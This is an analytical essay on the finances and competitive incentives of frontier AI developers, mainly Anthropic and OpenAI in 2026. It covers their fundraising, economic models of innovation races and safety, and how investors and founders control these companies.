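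Amazon's terms reward OpenAI for moving quickly towards either a stock market listing or a more capable system. Anthropic mentions no such condition in its statements about its funding rounds. A developer that doesn't need the money can refuse terms like Amazon's, or accept them and ignore the reward.

OpenAI submitted a confidential prospectus in June, a week after Anthropic did. It said a listing might take a while because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", CBS News reported in *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Investors had just approached OpenAI about a funding round at a $1.2 trillion valuation, but the company thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*. One person familiar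 with the talks said the extra money could let OpenAI delay its listing by one or two quarters.

So OpenAI was trying to raise private money to give itself time, which a company with its own surplus already has. It asked for $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion in October, and then lowered the target to about $20 billion. Investors wired $11 billion on November 6, with up to $9 billion to follow, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). That is about as much as OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for a single quarter.

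Most of what the public knows about the rest of the round comes from one newspaper, the Financial Times. It reported the first talks on September 15, the lower target on October 30 and the difficulty of finding the remaining money on December 1. The December report relied on six unnamed people familiar with the fundraising. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) and *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (The News International, 2026) all retell that report, so they count as one source.

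Separate reporting supports parts of the story. The Wall Street Journal reported in October that OpenAI had raised less than half of the original $30 billion, and the $11 billion figure comes from Bloomberg. The December report is the main evidence for the claims that OpenAI gave investors more time to commit and that it now plans to list in the first half of 2027, after first expecting to do so in 2026. Faisal's account of that report also quotes an adviser who said that none of their wealthy clients wanted to take part, and that OpenAI's existing investors had needed "lots of arm twisting".

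OpenAI disputed this pessimistic account and pointed to its growth. It has told investors to expect $105 billion of revenue in 2027, three times its forecast for 2026. The News International quotes the Financial Times's view that it is too soon to say OpenAI has missed its chance to lead the industry.

### Need or opportunity?

The four fundraisings make it possible to check whether money went to the company that needed it:

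| Company and month | Amount | Valuation | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, March | $122 billion | $852 billion | $35 billion depended on a listing or a technological milestone |
| Anthropic, May | $65 billion | $965 billion | Included $15 billion that cloud companies had already promised |
| OpenAI, November | $11 billion so far | $1.25 trillion | OpenAI had first asked for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more |
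| Anthropic, November | $117.6 billion | about $1.5 trillion | Anthropic enlarged the sale and set the price above its target range |

Anthropic raised $182.6 billion in its two sales and OpenAI $133 billion, including the conditional money. If companies raised money only when they needed it to pay their bills, OpenAI would have raised more. Anthropic seems to have taken an opportunity, raising money twice in six months while investors were offering a lot of it.

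OpenAI's record also suggests that need has little to do with how much a company can raise. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that growth had slowed in the first half of the year and picked up after a new model came out in June, according to Deutscher. By that account, OpenAI raised $122 billion while growth was slow and struggled to raise $20 billion after it picked up. It was making large losses both times. The second time, the price was almost 50% higher, and some investors cut their commitments as AI shares fell. The buyers were also different. Amazon and Nvidia, which invested in March, sell computing services and chips, so they had business reasons to invest that an ordinary fund doesn't have.

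The stronger version of Baker and Wurgler's argument, that Anthropic sold because its shares were overpriced, is harder to support. Anthropic's valuation and sales both rose by more than half between May and November, so the price investors paid rose only from about 21 times run-rate revenue to about 23 times. The November price was also well below the $2 trillion first expected, according to Faisal. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's first day of trading came as American share indexes hit seven-month lows. A company trying to sell at the top would have preferred early October. But Deutscher cites a Wall Street Journal report that one of Anthropic's shareholders had suggested a valuation closer to $1 trillion, which would mean that the November buyers overpaid by half.

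Relative to revenue, OpenAI raised money on better terms than Anthropic in November, even though its losses were much larger. Its $1.25 trillion valuation was about 31 times its third-quarter revenue at an annual rate, compared with 22 times for Anthropic's $1.5 trillion. OpenAI might have filled its round quickly at $900 billion, but it had trouble raising money at a price it was willing to accept. Two investors told the Financial Times that it may have to accept a valuation below $1.25 trillion when it lists.

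The two companies also differed in ways unrelated to self-funding. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about seven times its revenue for all of 2025, while OpenAI forecast that its 2026 revenue would be less than three times the previous year's. Investors who care mostly about growth would have preferred Anthropic even if it had been losing money. Over the latest quarter, though, the two grew at almost the same rate, and OpenAI may even have had the better models. Mowshowitz wrote in October that Anthropic had gone through a period when its models were worse in practice than its rivals', and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. This makes it less likely that investors preferred Anthropic simply because its product was better.

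Investors may also have trusted Anthropic's figures more, which would fit Myers and Majluf. Anthropic published full accounts before its sale. OpenAI's prospectus was still confidential, and in September it had told investors that its annualized revenue was nearly $20 billion lower than it had said the month before. According to Landymore, investors complained that they couldn't see the company's underlying finances clearly. When outsiders are unsure what a company is worth, they pay less for its shares, and a company that has to sell anyway must accept the lower price.

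Raising money early may also have helped Anthropic by making it harder for OpenAI to raise money, though the evidence for this is thin. The two companies draw on similar investors, and Dina reported in October that OpenAI had wanted to finish its round before Anthropic listed. An investor in both told the Financial Times that OpenAI was "the biggest loser" from Anthropic's listing. This is a little like Bolton and Scharfstein's model, except that the richer company uses up the funding available to its rival instead of cutting prices. However, OpenAI had lowered both its valuation and its target before Anthropic sold any shares to the public, and Altman said in November that demand for AI shares far exceeded the supply. Anthropic's valuation may have hurt OpenAI more than the amount it raised did, because a $1.25 trillion valuation for OpenAI was hard to justify when a profitable rival was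 valued at $1.5 trillion. There is also no sign that any rival was trying to starve Anthropic of funds, and Google and Microsoft, which have the money to try, bought its shares.

The best explanation for how much Anthropic raised is that it wanted a reserve against bad years. If its growth nearly stopped, Anthropic would run out of cash around September 2028 without the May round, or in late 2029 with it. Adding November's money would carry it past the end of 2030. If growth continues at even half its recent rate, the company won't need any of the new money for its existing contracts. It could then keep the cash as insurance, or use it to sign more contracts and become dependent on investors again.

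Covering its costs gave Anthropic more control over when to sell shares. If investors had offered half as much per share in November, the company could have canceled the sale and tried again a year or two later. OpenAI could postpone its listing only by finding other investors, and each quarter of delay cost it about $11 billion.

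## Why would a developer with large revenues have to keep scaling?

A developer that can choose when to sell shares may still have to keep scaling because its rivals release better models. Customers may switch to those models, the developer's older models may lose their value, and researchers may prefer to work where they have more compute. AI that speeds up AI research could add to the pressure by helping a leader pull further ahead. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports some of these reasons better than others.

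### What could happen to a developer that stops improving

OpenAI's sales in 2026 suggest that customers respond to new models. Its president said growth picked up after the company released one in June. But Anthropic's revenue grew about as fast in the third quarter, so both companies were probably gaining from growth in total AI spending rather than mostly taking customers from each other. In such a market, a developer that stopped improving its models might miss out on new business well before its existing customers left.

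Anthropic would be hurt just by failing to win new business, because it has signed contracts suited to a much larger company. If its sales stayed at their third-quarter pace, they would not cover its costs over the following year. A developer with the same sales and fewer commitments could go longer without growing. So a company's earlier decisions to scale create part of the pressure to keep scaling.

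Falling prices limit how long a model stays profitable. Gilbert (2006), in *Where Are We in the Competition-Innovation Debate?*, describes the extreme case, in which two companies with the same technology push its price down to the cost of supplying it and earn nothing from their research. A smaller fall can also eliminate the profit. The model in Amodei's example earns twice what it costs, so it would make no profit if competition halved its price and customers used it as much as before.

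Anthropic's price cuts and discounts in the third quarter cost it about a tenth of the revenue growth it would otherwise have had, a far milder effect than the collapse in margins that Patel expected for a developer that stopped training new models. But Anthropic hadn't stopped, so its results don't show how fast its prices would have fallen if it had.

A profitable developer could also let others go first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, points out that late movers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes in the market. It cites studies which found that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. Following the leader would let a developer spend less, but it would still have to scale because the frontier would keep moving.

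A developer may also have to keep buying chips to attract and keep researchers, who need them for experiments. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, treats customers, capability research and safety research as competing uses of the same compute, so a developer that buys less has less to offer its researchers. Askell and colleagues count research talent among the scarce resources that an early leader can acquire before its rivals. It is hard to tell from the companies' accounts how much this matters, since Anthropic, for example, may have needed the chips it rented at short notice mainly for customers. Researchers also care about pay, colleagues and a company's approach to safety, so I put less weight on this reason than on customers or prices.

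AI that speeds up AI research could matter more than any of these, and Mowshowitz reads it as central to Anthropic's plans. Gan's model illustrates how a lead might then grow. It covers the period from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. By the end, the same compute produces research ten times as fast as at the start. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, but the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half three.

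Suppose a rival follows the same path three months behind. The leader has covered 4% of the distance when the rival starts, and the rival is only about halfway when the leader finishes. The gap in capability has grown twelvefold even though the delay is still three months.

These figures are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the tenfold acceleration. But developers may act on such expectations before anyone knows if they are right. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the heads of the leading companies appear to believe that winning the race could decide humanity's future, and that this belief affects how they compete whether or not it is accurate.

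### Do existing profits make a company less eager to innovate?

A company that replaces its own profitable product loses the profit it was making from the old one. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) compares a monopoly with an inventor who sells to a competitive industry. If an invention would raise the monopoly's profit from P to P′, the monopoly gains only P′ − P. The inventor has no old profit to lose and can gain as much as P′. Arrow concluded that the monopoly has less reason to invent.

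Richard Gilbert and David Newbery reached the opposite result in a 1982 model, which Gilbert explains in the later survey. In the model, a newcomer competes with the monopoly for the invention. If the monopoly loses, it has to share a market it would otherwise have kept to itself. It therefore has more reason to win than if it could lose and carry on as before, and may be willing to outspend the newcomer.

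Ferrow, the hypothetical developer, can illustrate both results. Suppose it now makes $10 billion a year from its current model, and would make $30 billion if it alone had the next one:

| Situation | Ferrow's profit with the next model | Ferrow's profit without it | Value of the next model to Ferrow | Value to a newcomer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody will build the model if Ferrow doesn't | $30 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion, if it could build the model instead |
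| A newcomer will build it if Ferrow doesn't, and some customers will stay with the old model | $30 billion | $4 billion | $26 billion | $15 billion |
| A newcomer will build it if Ferrow doesn't, and the old model will become worthless | $30 billion | nothing | $30 billion | $30 billion |

In the second case, the newcomer would earn only $15 billion because its new model would have to compete with Ferrow's old one. Ferrow has more at stake, so it would pay more to build the new model first. Arrow's result holds only when Ferrow can wait without the risk that a newcomer builds it first.

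Frontier developers can't safely delay replacing their own models. Arrow's argument about monopolies applies to companies protected by barriers that keep others out. It treats a company with a temporary monopoly, which new firms can attack with their own innovations, as "more nearly competitive than monopolistic". Several companies are already working on models that could replace Anthropic's and OpenAI's current ones. Either company would lose much of its present profit or revenue if it stopped developing new models, so it gives up little by replacing its own products.

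Gilbert and Newbery's assumptions don't fit AI perfectly either. In their model, the company that spends the most is certain to win a patent, which keeps everyone else from using the new technology. An AI developer that builds the best model may have only a few months before a rival builds a similar one. That makes each lead less valuable, but the developer also has to build a better model soon to stay ahead.

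Arrow's result can hold again when the outcome of research is uncertain. Gilbert describes a 1983 model by Jennifer Reinganum in which spending on research raises the chance of a discovery without guaranteeing it. The established company keeps earning its old profits until somebody succeeds, so it is in less of a hurry. It invests less than its challenger if the discovery would make the old product obsolete, but it can invest more than twice as much if the old product would remain a close substitute.

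AI seems closer to the second situation. Developers can keep selling an older model at a lower price after they release a better one. Trout also describes adding data and computing power as a reliable way to improve capabilities, which makes the competition a bit more like Gilbert and Newbery's, where spending decides the winner. *Product Innovation Incentives* models a monopoly that can sell an old and a new product side by side. The monopoly has more reason than a separate competitor to introduce the new product if it is better than the old one, and less reason if it is worse.

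Google may have been in both positions. Its search business earns money from advertising, and an assistant that answers questions directly could replace some of those searches. That gave Google a reason to hold back while nobody else offered one. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, the New York Times called it a "code red" for Google's search business in a headline that Trout cites. The same advertising profits then gave Google a reason to build a competing product.

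### How cheaper money affects a race

Existing profits affect how much a developer wants to win, and self-funding also changes how much it costs to compete. The following example of a contest between two firms uses invented figures and is meant only to separate the cost of outside money from the pressure that comes with it.

Ferrow and a rival compete for a prize worth V. Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending, so a firm that spends $60 billion against its rival's $40 billion has a 60% chance. Each dollar a firm spends costs it 1 + λ − s, where λ is the outside-finance premium and s is the benefit from impressing investors, perhaps through a higher valuation at its next share sale. For a firm that uses its own cash, λ is zero.

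If Ferrow spends x and its rival spends y, one more dollar raises Ferrow's chance of winning by y/(x + y)². Ferrow keeps spending until that extra chance is worth only as much as the dollar costs:

V × y/(x + y)² = 1 + λ − s

When both firms face the same costs, they spend the same amount, and the equation simplifies to x = V/(4(1 + λ − s)). When their costs differ, each firm spends V times its rival's cost per dollar, divided by the square of the two costs added together. For a prize of $400 billion and an outside-finance premium of 0.25, this gives:

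| Who relies on investors | Benefit from impressing them (s) | Ferrow spends | Rival spends | Ferrow's chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 0 | $80 billion | $80 billion | 50% |
| Both | 0.45 | $125 billion | $125 billion | 50% |
| Neither | 0 | $100 billion | $100 billion | 50% |
| Only the rival | 0 | $98.8 billion | $79.0 billion | 56% |
| Only the rival | 0.45 for the rival | $98.8 billion | $123.5 billion | 44% |

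Self-funding slows this race only when investors' reward for spending, s, is larger than the premium they charge, λ. If investors charge a premium and don't reward spending, both firms raise their spending from $80 billion to $100 billion once they can fund themselves. If investors reward spending by 45 cents on the dollar, both firms cut their spending from $125 billion to $100 billion when they become self-funding.

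For Anthropic, the premium may be fairly small. The first day of trading suggests it was about 17 cents on the dollar. If so, self-funding would slow a company like Anthropic only if impressing investors were worth more than 17 cents per dollar of spending.

It also matters whether the rival still depends on investors. If only Ferrow stops depending on investors who reward spending, it cuts its spending by about $26 billion, but the rival cuts by less than $2 billion. Ferrow's chance of winning falls from 50% to 44%. A company might accept the lower chance in return for less pressure, but its restraint does little to slow its rival.

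Cheaper money doesn't make the two firms in this contest better off if both of them get it. When both use outside money and gain nothing from impressing investors, each wins $200 billion on average and pays $100 billion, including the premium. When both fund themselves, these amounts stay the same, because each firm puts everything it saves into competing with the other.

The contest model leaves out at least two things that could make self-funded firms spend more. Investors sometimes won't provide the full amount at a price the company will accept, as OpenAI found in the autumn of 2026. A company with its own cash avoids that limit. Rising revenue may also lead both firms to value the prize more highly. If they valued it at $500 billion, two self-funded firms would spend $125 billion each, as much as they did under pressure from investors.

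### Does a race make developers less careful?

A developer could spend more on scaling and still take care over safety, and competition encourages some kinds of care. Trout argues that developers have good commercial reasons to fix frequent errors that annoy customers, but much less reason to guard against rare catastrophes, since that work is unlikely to win them business. Trout recommends mandatory insurance for such catastrophes and works for a company that insures against AI risks, so the argument suits Trout's employer, but the distinction is reasonable.

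Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, set by chance, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Skipping precautions therefore makes a team more likely to win, but also makes a disaster more likely if it does.

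Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing. At e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. If capability also ranges from 0 to 1, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | How much they mind losing (e) | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
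| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this table, risk rises with the number of teams, though Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Risk is lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has no special reason to cut corners.

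The model doesn't include money, but a developer's finances could affect e. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost would be hurt more than one whose revenue would continue, so self-funding could make a developer more careful. Large purchase commitments would have the opposite effect, since a company that owes as much for compute as Anthropic does could not easily survive coming second.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a race with similar incentives. It paired online participants, each representing a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had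 a 20% chance of ending after each one.

The player who had moved furthest won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

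A little unsafe development is very tempting under these rules, even with a 90% maximum. In a nine-round game, two players who always choose safe development earn 59 units each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins outright and averages about 99 units after allowing for the risk. If both always choose unsafe development, they average less than 7 units each.

The main analysis covered 2,888 choices by 338 people, starting from the second round:

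| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Unsafe choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would help explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10% group later, and its higher rate of unsafe choices suggests that risk does matter when it is low enough.

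The clearest pattern was that players copied their opponents. Among players who had just chosen safe development and were in an average position, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 80% higher if the opponent had just made one. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen safe development, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimated odds of another were lower for those further behind.

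The experiment is better evidence that unsafe behavior spreads between rivals than that losing causes it. It also doesn't show whether money helps, because every pair had the same prize and nobody had investors or savings. A developer's managers have far more to lose than a few pounds, and they answer to other people.

Gan's model from November 2026 adds a shared danger, since a catastrophe at any of its three labs wipes out the future value of all three. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to devote to capability research. Each gains from arriving early, partly because this improves its chance of winning a commercial prize.

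| | Three labs racing | One rule that binds all three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of compute spent on capability research | 50% | 0.06% |
| Length of the period | 18 months | 69 months |
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% | 6% |

The 75% also comes from the AI Futures Project's scenario. When Gan started from 25% instead, a common rule reduced the risk to 3.8%. These numbers are useful for comparing incentives, but they aren't forecasts.

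In the main version of the model, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, by at least 8.3%. Under a common rule, the delay would be worthwhile for a reduction of 0.25%. The ordinary loss from waiting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of the racing lab's figure. Another 0.5 points arise because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, and the remaining 7.5 come from competition for the prize. Gan chose the strength of that competition to make the labs spend half their compute on research, so its large share of the total results mostly from the assumption that they race.

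Relief from impatient investors would make only a modest difference in this model. Suppose investors made each lab four times as impatient, so that it discounted the future by 1% a month instead of 0.25%. With everything else unchanged, a racing lab would demand a 10.5% reduction in hazard before accepting a month's delay. Without those investors, it would demand 8.3%, still 33 times what a common rule would require. Revenue from customers makes no difference, because Gan leaves it out of what the labs maximize.

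A single lab that holds back also reduces risk much less than a rule for everyone would. If one lab cuts its research to 0.06% of compute, its rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is about a quarter of the improvement from a common rule. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it can reduce risk but doesn't slow the race.

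### Could a secure lead give a developer room to slow down?

A developer far enough ahead might be able to take more care without losing the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when all teams know each other's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams. With e = 1, a lead of 0.2 gives an 80% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.8 cuts that chance to 20%. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that in races with no finishing line, a larger gap gives the leader less reason to trade safety for speed.

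Research on patent races suggests that a company with a secure lead can sometimes ease off. Gilbert compares such a company to a sailing boat that only has to block its rivals' wind and doesn't need to put up more sail. In these models, companies compete hardest when they are nearly level, and a follower that can't catch up may leave the race. The result depends heavily on how predictable research is. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg et al., 1983) notes that in models without uncertainty, even a tiny advantage can be enough to keep a rival out. When luck matters, followers have a reason to keep trying. In some of Ulrich Doraszelski's simulations, which Gilbert also describes, the leader relaxes and the follower works harder to catch up.

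A moderate lead might not do much to reduce the pressure on a developer to keep scaling. In Gan's model, a lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with a third if all three are level. The model's formula implies that the competitive gain from arriving another month earlier is 2.5% of a lab's expected payoff when the three are level, 2.1% when it has a one-year lead, and about 1.3% when it has a two-year lead.

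No independent developer seems to have had that kind of lead in 2026. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's models had fallen behind its rivals' for a time, and OpenAI was still outspending Anthropic with investors' money.

A shorter lead could still be valuable if most of the danger comes late. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the progress, a half that takes only three months at full speed. A lab with a three-month lead could spend six months on that half and finish level with its rival, or spend less than six and finish ahead.

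## How much influence do investors keep over a company that no longer needs their money?

A lead over rivals helps a developer slow down only if the people who control the company are willing to give up some revenue. Investors can influence that decision through funding, their votes, the share price and the supply of chips. Having enough cash mostly removes the threat that they will withhold funding, but largely leaves the other three in place.

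### How investors can put pressure on a developer

Investors have the most power over a company when it is about to run out of money, because they can ask for something in return for the next payment. Amazon, for example, attached conditions to $35 billion of its investment in OpenAI. A company that can pay its own bills can turn down money that comes with such conditions.

Lenders also set conditions, and they can usually demand repayment or charge more if the borrower breaks them. These rights last until the borrower repays, however profitable it has become. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a March agreement that lets Anthropic pay its chip rent to Broadcom with up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while in breach, and the interest is added to the debt each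 quarter. A $1 billion note left unpaid for five years would grow to $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one. Anthropic could probably use its cash reserve to avoid issuing many of these notes, which would keep Broadcom's influence as a lender small.

Shareholders keep their votes when a company can fund itself. In an ordinary listed company, shareholders elect the board, and the board can replace the chief executive even in a record year. A large cash balance may even attract shareholders who want the company to pay it out.

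The share price also matters to a company that has no plans to sell shares, partly because it pays its employees in shares. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic recorded about $2.3 billion of share-based pay and other charges that used no cash. Paying all of that in cash would have taken two thirds of the company's free cash flow. Anthropic's ability to fund itself therefore depends partly on its employees believing that the shares will hold their value. If the price halved, the company would have to issue twice as many shares to pay them the same amount.

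Employees can also put pressure on a company directly. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back four days later. Fortune (2026) attributes the reversal to a threat by nearly all of the company's 770 employees to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its main supplier of compute. Press reports at the time said the staff had been about to sell some of their shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. They may have had other reasons to want Altman back, but they shared a financial interest in his return with the investors. A surplus would not have helped the board much, since OpenAI could not have operated without its staff.

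Sources give different reasons for the dismissal. Fortune's article repeats reports that safety was part of the reason, while Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, cites an independent review that blamed a breakdown in trust. The board had the legal power to remove its chief executive but could not sustain the decision for a week.

Strategic investors also have influence because they supply things that a company can't quickly buy elsewhere. Anthropic's funding announcements mentioned no milestones, but the contracts it published in October include some. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to Anthropic's revenue, and that Amazon's funding depends on how much computing capacity arrives. Anthropic blacked out the targets. A developer with plenty of cash can afford to miss a revenue target and go without the funding tied to it.

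A company that no longer needs an investor's money can't as easily go without that investor's chips. Anthropic expects to need more of Google's chips from 2028, and Google, which sells a competing model, will negotiate that supply. Anthropic limits this risk by buying from several companies, but most of them also develop AI models, so switching suppliers often means relying on a different rival.

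### What managers do when investors can't stop them

The best-known argument that spare cash frees managers from investors is in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986). Jensen, an economist, observed that a company raising money for a project has to let outsiders examine the project first, and that managers avoid this when they use the company's own cash. He thought this freedom was bad and expected managers to spend too much on growth, because running a larger company brings them more power and usually more pay.

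His main example was the American oil industry. Oil prices rose about tenfold in the 1970s, which gave the oil companies enormous cash flows, but they had too few good places to drill. They kept exploring, often for returns below the cost of capital, and bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil acquired the owner of a department store chain, and Exxon went into office equipment.

Jensen defines free cash flow more strictly than accountants do, as the cash left after a company has funded every project expected to earn more than the cost of capital. An AI developer that could profitably use far more compute than it can afford has no free cash flow in this sense, even if its accounts show a surplus. Jensen thought such fast-growing companies would have to keep returning to investors, who would inspect their plans each time. Anthropic's listing partly fits this pattern. The company didn't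 need the money for its current costs, but it had to publish its accounts and many of its contracts to raise it.

Jensen's argument applies to caution as well as to growth. Suppose Ferrow, the hypothetical developer, has $10 billion left after paying for every profitable project. Its managers could spend it on an extra training run that will earn back only $7 billion. Or they could delay the release of their next model by three months to test it, losing $3 billion in sales. Either choice would make shareholders $3 billion poorer, so investors who cared only about returns would refuse to fund it. With its own cash, Ferrow can do whichever its managers prefer.

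The effect of self-funding on safety therefore depends on what managers want, and research on other industries gives conflicting answers. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) studied American state laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Each law applied to companies incorporated in that state, wherever their factories were, so managers of factories in the same place could have different levels of protection. At the protected companies, wages rose, and managers closed fewer old factories but opened fewer new ones. Productivity and profits fell. These managers seem to have used their freedom to avoid difficult changes rather than to expand their companies.

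Frontier developers do not closely resemble the oil companies or the factories. Anthropic's and OpenAI's leaders chose to enter a fast-moving industry, and many of them think the technology could transform the world, so a quiet life probably appeals to them less than to the average factory owner. Their concern about the technology's dangers might lead them to slow down, or persuade them that they should build the most capable system themselves.

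Jensen proposed debt as a remedy for wasteful managers, because a company that owes interest every year has less money to waste. Compute contracts also use up a developer's spare cash, but while interest payments leave less money for expansion, these contracts commit the money to expansion years in advance.

### Do stock markets make companies impatient?

For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 American finance executives and interviewed another 20. If their company looked likely to miss an earnings target, 80% of those surveyed said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance. About 55% said they would delay a new project, even if the delay cost the company some value. More than 80% said that meeting targets helped them build credibility with investors, and a similar number said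 it helped the share price.

The executives were saying what they would do, not reporting what they had done, though people seem unlikely to exaggerate a habit that makes them look bad. If managers at a listed developer behave the same way, safety research could be more vulnerable to cuts than scaling. Anthropic can't cancel most of its compute contracts, so in a bad quarter it would have to cut costs it can still change, such as research that doesn't improve a product.

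In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015) tried to measure impatience by comparing investment by listed American companies with investment by private ones of similar size in the same industry. The private companies invested roughly 7% of their assets a year and the listed ones roughly 4%. Private companies also raised their investment much more when their opportunities improved. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, as one would expect if managers of listed companies were holding back investment to protect their earnings.

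Other comparisons found the opposite. In *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?*, Gilje and Taillard (2016) examined nearly 75,000 natural gas projects in the United States. When gas prices rose, listed companies increased their drilling more than private ones did. Private companies often sold their most expensive opportunities to listed companies, probably because they couldn't raise the money to develop them. In *Investment Differences between Public and Private Firms*, Feldman, Kawano, Patel and colleagues (2021) used tax returns, which cover a much more representative set of companies. They found that listed companies invested more overall, especially in research and development, and that companies shifted their investment towards research after listing.

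A frontier developer looks more like a gas driller than like the typical company in Asker and colleagues' data. It needs a great deal of capital to pursue its opportunities, so a stock listing is more likely to speed up its spending than to slow it down, unless shareholders stop believing that the spending will pay off.

A listing may also change the kind of research a company does. Companies that list differ from those that don't, so *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compares companies that completed a listing with companies that applied and then withdrew. Because withdrawing could itself be a sign of trouble, the study uses the fact that companies are more likely to withdraw if the Nasdaq index falls in the two months after they apply. Such a fall shouldn't have much effect on the quality of a company's research years later, except by stopping its listing.

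The companies that went public produced about as many patents over the following five years as they would have otherwise, but other inventors cited those patents about 40% less. Some of the best inventors left, and those who stayed did less original work. The companies partly made up for this by buying technology from others. Bernstein found a smaller decline in citations where the chief executive also chaired the board and so had less to fear from shareholders.

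The result is relevant to safety research, much of which is exploratory and hard for outsiders to judge, although patent citations don't measure safety directly. It also gives some support to founders who say they need protection from shareholders to do unusual work. Anthropic's chief executive doesn't chair its board, but his sister Daniela Amodei does, and the founders have far stronger protection than a chief executive gains by also being chair.

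### Who can vote at Anthropic

Anthropic designed its shares so that people who put up the money would have little control. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' extra votes were meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders, and that Anthropic's leaders had never had such votes before. The Anthropic prospectus sets out five classes of shares:

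| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| N | Mainly strategic partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
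| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

When the founders agree, the single Class F share lets them decide any general vote. They would win by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every other shareholder voted against them. Selling more Class A shares doesn't reduce the founders' percentage of the vote (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so Anthropic can raise more money from investors without giving up any control.

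The listing removed a formal power that investors had. Before it, investors with voting preferred shares elected one of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, an analysis by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). Under the new rules, the holders of Class F and Class A shares together elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose, and the founders have most of those votes. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of the three seats. Ortutay's worry that a listing would bring new pressure to deliver profits may still be justified, but the pressure would have to come through the share price rather than votes.

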